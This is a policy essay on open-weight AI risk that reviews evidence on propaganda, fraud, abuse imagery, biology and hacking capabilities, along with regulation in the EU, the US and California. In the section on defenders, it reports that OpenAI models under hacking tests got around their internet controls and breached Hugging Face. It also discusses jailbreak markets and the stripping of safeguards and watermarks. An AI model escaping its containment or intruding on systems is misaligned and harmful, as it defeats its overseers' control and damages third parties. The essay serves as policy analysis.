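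Propagandists also use hosted models. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russians had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranians invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under their names. Both campaigns seem to have achieved at least as much as a typical CopyCop site, so propagandists do not need open weights.

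Still, OpenAI caught them and closed their accounts, and Meta could not have done either to CopyCop. Published cases probably understate the use of open models, because a host can search its own records for suspicious users, while investigators learn about a privately run model only if its operators leave traces. That makes it hard to compare the two kinds of misuse by counting cases.

Fraud is harder to judge. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of altered models in cybercrime, reports that criminals increasingly build malicious services on them. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, found criminals turning to uncensored models, models that other criminals had designed for them, and jailbroken versions of legitimate services. In *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, Greig quotes Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace on an emerging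 market for jailbreaks, which spares buyers the work of developing their own.

This evidence shows that criminals find open models useful, but not that victims lose more money than they would if criminals had only hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues asked for evidence of such additional losses in the case of phishing. Their complaint about missing evidence still applies to fraud and political propaganda.

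The evidence on sexual images is much stronger, and both sides accept it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online, has reported a steep increase, from 4,512 AI-generated images in all of 2025 to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), these figures cover only still images, and the amount of video is also growing.

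A British service for children had already received 420 reports in 2026 from children who believed someone had faked or altered sexual images of them, more than the 397 in all of 2025.

The totals depend partly on how hard analysts look, and they do not separate images made with open models from the rest. The missing breakdown matters because people also misuse hosted models. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot hosted by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people. xAI had all the control that Harris wants developers to keep, and it failed to prevent this. A regulator can still order xAI to change Grok, but such an order would not work for image generators already on private computers.

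### Biological and cyber risk

The most frightening examples in this debate come from biology, where there is so far little evidence of harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Those with help from language models were not significantly more likely to complete a core set of tasks than those without it. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they saw which group had done better, and independent judges assessed the results.

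This is better evidence than an exam score, because a model that knows the right answer may still fail to get a beginner through an experiment. AISI had found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people with only the internet. Together, the two results suggest that models helped beginners more with planning than with working at the bench.

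But the trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a modest benefit, which could matter if the few people who want to kill thousands get it. It provides even less evidence about how much the models would help a trained biologist with bad intentions.

OpenAI tested what the more capable kind of attacker could do with its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. This version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for "High" capability. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to biological capabilities, but some other open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests,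 according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This test fits Kapoor and colleagues' idea of marginal risk and addresses Harris's warning about fine-tuning. Few attackers could match OpenAI's skill at training models, so the result is reassuring about gpt-oss at the time of release. It is less reassuring about the model's later risk, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. AISI found in late 2024 that better supporting software could raise a model's success rate on programming tasks by almost 40%. OpenAI also judged the safety of its own product, partly by comparing it with what competitors had already released.

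Cybersecurity capabilities are rising so fast that any result from 2025 already seems dated. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on individual hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in its own tests.

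The lag was longer on complete attacks. AISI tests these on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got roughly as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. A run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

A few weeks later the two institutes tested Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. This kind of network has no defenders watching it and contains a deliberate way in, so one success does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank. But CAISI thinks the model could attack small, poorly defended businesses on its own if someone gave it initial access.

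On a separate test of exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 did not take control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. This result qualifies R Street's argument that older open-weight models had matched Claude Mythos within weeks. That argument was about finding security flaws, and turning a flaw into a working attack seems considerably harder.

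Even so, measuring the lag this way may make open models look less dangerous than they are. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but a criminal with an ordinary account gets a version that may refuse his requests and may also report him. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal who is bad at jailbreaking might well find Kimi K3 more useful, even though it is less capable.

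Alexander also counts on this lag to give defenders advance notice. If closed models find a new class of flaws in February, hospitals and water companies have perhaps until June or September to fix theirs. Z.ai seems to accept some of this reasoning. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at hacking, and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks still gives hospitals little time to fix their systems.

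The gap in general capability is similarly small. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August GLM-5.3 scored 60 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind Claude Opus 5. By early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on another of the company's indexes, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). AISI warns that its hacking results cannot establish that biology has followed the same course. If it has, anyone can now download a model better than those in the novice trial. The evidence on hacking now supports Harris more than it did, while the evidence on biology still favours Kapoor and colleagues, though it comes from weaker models.

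### Do defenders gain?

In July 2026 some OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they then compromised part of Hugging Face's working systems, using tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

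Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through. The Record reports that the team first tried leading closed models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The team then used GLM-5.2, running on its own hardware, to reconstruct what had happened, and found that the intruder had gained enough control to change the company's private source code. The logs contained stolen credentials, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that running the model locally kept these inside the company.

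This is a real example of something open-source advocates had mostly described in theory. The company needed help immediately, the closed models refused to provide it, and an open one did the job. GLM-5.2 was also a reasonable choice for the task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes two outside evaluations in which it performed about as well as leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

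One case cannot show how often this happens, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because, unlike a small hospital, it has engineers who can set up a very large model in an emergency. It has an obvious interest in telling the story, too. And GLM-5.2 helped investigate the break-in rather than stop it.

Part of the problem was that the closed companies could not tell a defender from an attacker, and they can do something about that. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access. If the team had already had such access, it might not have needed an open model to read the logs, but it would have had to send them to an outside company, which could have been the one whose models had just broken in.

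Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, because a company like Hugging Face can use a new model as quickly as any criminal, while most organisations have to wait for somebody else to build it into a product they already use.

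## What Harris asked governments to do, and what happened

The first recommendation in the long version of Harris's essay is to pause all new releases of open-weight models until defenders catch up. During the pause, governments would set a binding deadline for social networks, messaging apps and suppliers of dangerous materials to improve their defences. Developers could release models again once they met new rules and nobody could remove a model's safeguards for much less than the cost of training a similar one.

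The other recommendations fall into three groups: rules for AI systems, rules for the channels and suppliers that attackers depend on, and work for governments to do themselves.

### Rules for AI systems

These rules would apply to closed and open-weight models alike. Developers would have to register every model above a risk threshold, including those already released. A regulator could block a model that failed its tests and revoke the licence of a developer that repeatedly broke the rules. Some of the rules are much harder than others for an open-weight developer:

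| Proposal | Could an open-weight developer comply? |
| --- | --- |
| Registration | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing and independent audits | Yes, before release, but not for versions that other people make later |
| Disclosing the training data and leaving out personal data and weapons material | Yes, though fine-tuning can put the material back |
| Access for outside researchers before release | Yes |
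| Reporting failures to a government authority | Partly, because the developer can't see how people use the model |
| Identity checks on buyers of powerful chips and cloud computing | The duty falls on the sellers |
| Liability for foreseeable misuse | Yes, but the developer can't limit its exposure after release |
| Watermarks that users can't easily disable | Harris knew of no open-weight developer that had managed it |
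| Safeguards that cost nearly as much to remove as a new model costs to train | No known method |

For powerful models, the last two would in practice ban publishing weights. Harris also wants every AI system without robust watermarking to shut down by a deadline "in the coming months", and sites such as Hugging Face to remove open-weight models that lack such watermarking. Another rule would deny approval to any system that people could abuse to remove watermarks from other content. Read literally, this rule would cover nearly every chatbot, open or closed.

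The identity checks would hinder a group that wanted to train a large model from scratch, but they would do little to stop someone from altering an existing one, because undoing the best data filtering can cost less than $100 in computing.

### Which models count as higher risk

Harris suggests five criteria, any one of which would mark a model as higher risk:

- Training used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences.
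- Training cost more than $100,000.
- The model has more than 10 billion parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights.
- It outperforms current models on at least one standard test of capability or risk.
- It can produce highly realistic images, audio or video.

Llama 2 13B, the second-smallest model in the Llama 2 family, has 13 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, about 1/640 of the 10^26 criterion. The model still counts as higher risk because it has more than 10 billion parameters.

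It also exceeds the cost limit. Meta reported 368,640 chip-hours for this model, which would cost about $660,000 at the $1.80 an hour that Kapoor and colleagues used. Even the 7-billion-parameter version, which is too small to meet the size criterion, would have cost about $330,000.

The limits on cost and size are therefore very strict, while the limit on computing power is loose. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A law that relied on that number alone would not have covered some of the best models in the world.

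Harris was right to want more than one criterion, and to suggest that a standards body adjust them regularly. The test of performance against current models seems the most useful, because it comes closest to measuring what a new release adds. The criterion on realistic media is also well justified. It would cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has only about a billion parameters, and the evidence of harm from open-weight models is strongest for sexual imagery. But the $100,000 limit would cover many harmless university projects.

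### Rules for channels and suppliers

The second group of proposals would help against models that people have already downloaded, which rules on new releases can't affect. Most of these proposals concern provenance data. Harris wants social networks, messaging apps and other distribution channels to adopt Content Credentials, a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA. The standard attaches a signed record of origin to a file, and the record reveals later tampering. Phone makers would build the same standard into their cameras, so that genuine photographs carry proof of their origin.

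A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID adds one, but in 2023 it covered only content from Google's own models.

Proof of origin for real photographs matters because a missing watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real. A fraudster with an open-weight generator will turn the watermark off. If most genuine pictures carried credentials, viewers could at least be suspicious of those without them. Until then, a picture may lack credentials only because it was taken on an old phone.

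Harris would also let platforms restrict accounts that can't show that a human runs them. These accounts could still post, but might lose the ability to advertise, message strangers or go viral. Users could show they are human with an identity document and a selfie, or through less intrusive signals such as typing rhythm and account age. This would make mass propaganda more expensive, whichever model generated it. It would also put pressure on people with good reasons to stay anonymous, although Harris says verification need not always disclose personal information.

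Harris's proposal on biological weapons is surprisingly mild. Government experts would advise suppliers of custom DNA and other dangerous materials on best practices for preventing misuse. He doesn't ask for a law requiring suppliers to screen orders, even though they can still refuse to ship DNA after a model has been released and can't be recalled.

In the third group, governments would set up a fast-moving regulator with the power to block models, pay for research on auditing and detection, and work towards a treaty or an international agency. AI developers would have to give fact-checkers tools for investigating fakes.

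### Objections to licensing, liability and watermarks

At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Senator John Kennedy asked what good licensing would do. Harris replied that doctors and lawyers need a licence and lose it if they violate their profession's code (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). The comparison suits closed models better, because a doctor who loses a licence has to stop treating patients, but a developer of open models who loses one can only stop publishing new models.

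Licensing also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) told NTIA that the government might have to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. If they treat model weights the same way, a rule requiring official permission to publish them would be hard to defend. Harris doesn't address this objection in his article.

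Harris would hold developers liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and he counts every risk in the article as foreseeable. Open-source advocates object that a developer can't control what strangers do with its model. Harris would answer that this is why it should think before publishing. That has some force, but the rule doesn't obviously distinguish a careful developer from a careless one if both are liable for the same crime by a stranger. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was more cautious at the hearing. She said that the law was very unclear about which companies in the chain were responsible, and that software security was not a promising precedent. But she thought liability could create useful incentives if lawmakers allocated it clearly.

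Harris's case is stronger against hosting sites, which can still act after a release. He told the senators that Runway ML, not Hugging Face, had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the site, and that people had since uploaded dozens more versions. A site could at least block uploads that carry the name of a model trained on child sexual abuse material. Margaret Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face but testified in a personal capacity, replied that checking for such material can be illegal and that filters may remove legitimate content. She preferred degrees of openness, where a site gives access to a risky model only to people who identify themselves or complete training. Access to LLaMA was similarly restricted, but the model leaked within days.

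Harris admits that watermarks will probably never be foolproof. He compares the problem to computer security, where developers keep patching flaws because attackers keep finding them. Only the developer of a closed model can keep making such fixes. Harris had some hope for Stable Signature, a method that builds the watermark into the weights of an image generator, so it can't be removed by deleting a line of code. In *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), Hu and colleagues removed the watermark by fine-tuning the model.

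### Europe's partial exemption

When Harris's long article appeared in December 2023, he feared that companies were about to win open models an exemption from the EU's AI Act. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI had welcomed the European Parliament's plan to spare open-source components from unnecessarily strict rules, but warned that the draft might still stifle open models. EleutherAI had asked for proportional requirements that treated open-source development differently.

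Negotiators reached a deal within a week of the article, and the companies got part of what they wanted. Under the final Act, developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Harris's figure. Llama 2's largest version used about 8 × 10^23, far below the Act's threshold, but Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, used about 3.8 × 10^25. Developers of models that pose systemic risk have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

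This is close to Harris's view that powerful open-weight models deserve no special treatment, though it includes no pause or licence. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets it order a recall. Recalling an open-weight model could get the file removed from major websites and stop European companies from building on it, but would not remove copies on private computers.

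### Washington chooses to monitor

The US consultation to which Harris contributed ended in a decision against restrictions. In July 2024, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press, in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, that this was the position "for now at least". According to *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, NTIA recommended instead that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the findings. NTIA weighed the marginal risk of open models against their benefits, as Kapoor and colleagues had urged, and kept the option of restricting powerful models later.

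That plan depended on continued government monitoring. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, in January 2025, and in July his administration published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open-weight models. The Action Plan let developers decide whether to publish weights. It also treated open models as strategically valuable because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt American ones as their standard. Some of the monitoring survived. CAISI now tests leading open-weight models, though usually after their release.

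At the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *Oversight of AI* on 17 September 2024, Harris argued that voluntary self-regulation doesn't work and that laws need "shalls rather than mays". He supported a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley that included licensing, liability and watermarking, but Congress did not enact it. He also warned the senators to expect lobbying for an open-source exemption and said no AI law should include one. By then he was calling "open weights" the clearest term, though he still used "unsecured".

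### California's laws

Harris told the senators that licensing, registration and liability would be too expensive for a state to enforce. He had helped draft two narrower California bills on election deepfakes, and Governor Newsom signed both on the day of the hearing. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who spread it.

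A federal district judge blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The same month, he struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Harris's proposals for distribution channels would face similar legal challenges wherever they require platforms to judge or restrict what people say.

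Laws about provenance data avoid some of this trouble because they require information about a file without banning its content. SB 942, which Newsom also signed in September 2024, applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in the output and offer a free tool for detecting it. If a company licenses its generator to someone who disables the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. That should work on business customers, but Harris pointed out in 2023 that criminals don't care about licence terms.

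AB 853, signed in October 2025, moved the start of these duties from January to August 2026 and added others that are close to Harris's proposals. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data in a file, and sites that offer models for download may not knowingly host a generator that doesn't put disclosures in its output. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must give users of new devices the option to embed provenance data in what they record.

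The duty on hosting sites is much narrower than the liability for misuse that Harris wanted. Someone could still download a compliant generator and delete the watermark at home, but the duty should make it harder to find a version with the watermark already removed. That matters because many of the people who make abusive images have little technical skill.

California was less willing to regulate the most powerful models. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, a thousand times Harris's cost limit. Newsom vetoed it twelve days after the hearing, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to get permission to release a model.

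### Chinese models and the bills in Congress

In 2023 Harris was mainly trying to restrain American companies such as Meta. By October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) was calling Chinese developers the global default for open-weight AI. It proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights, which is almost the opposite of the liability Harris wanted.

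The dispute had escalated in July. According to ComplexDiscovery, the White House accused Moonshot of distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and the Treasury threatened sanctions in the same week. The industry's open letter against restrictions arose from the same dispute.

An American pause on new releases would now leave Chinese developers free to continue. Harris recognized that countries could undercut one another, so he wanted international cooperation, and he noted that China was ahead of the United States in regulating AI. But his proposals depend on that cooperation much more now than when Meta made the leading open-weight models.

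The administration did the opposite when it left open-weight models out of its voluntary review. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the exemption covered models from US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. An essay in Tech Policy Press argued against the exemption, while acknowledging the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when attackers will remove them. That is a good reason to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, rather than skip testing.

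Congress had three proposals for regulating the most advanced models by early December 2026, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its rules for hosting sites.

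Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release and so comes closest to Harris's licensing scheme. Both rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally.

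The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents SAFE as a set of rules for frontier models and does not mention open weights. If the bills cover open weights, the power to block a release would matter most, since it applies while the developer still has the only copy. SAFE's emergency orders to halt a dangerous model would work well on a hosted model, but for a published one they could stop only the developer's own service and further official downloads.

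SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability covers copies that other people have modified, publishing a capable model's weights could become too risky for any company with money to lose, as under Harris's liability rule. If it doesn't, the rule would put less pressure on open-weight developers than on closed ones, whose models stay under their control.

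According to Hashim and colleagues, most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed models within 4 to 7 months. Even if Congress passes the bill now, that is about a year before most of the rules would apply.
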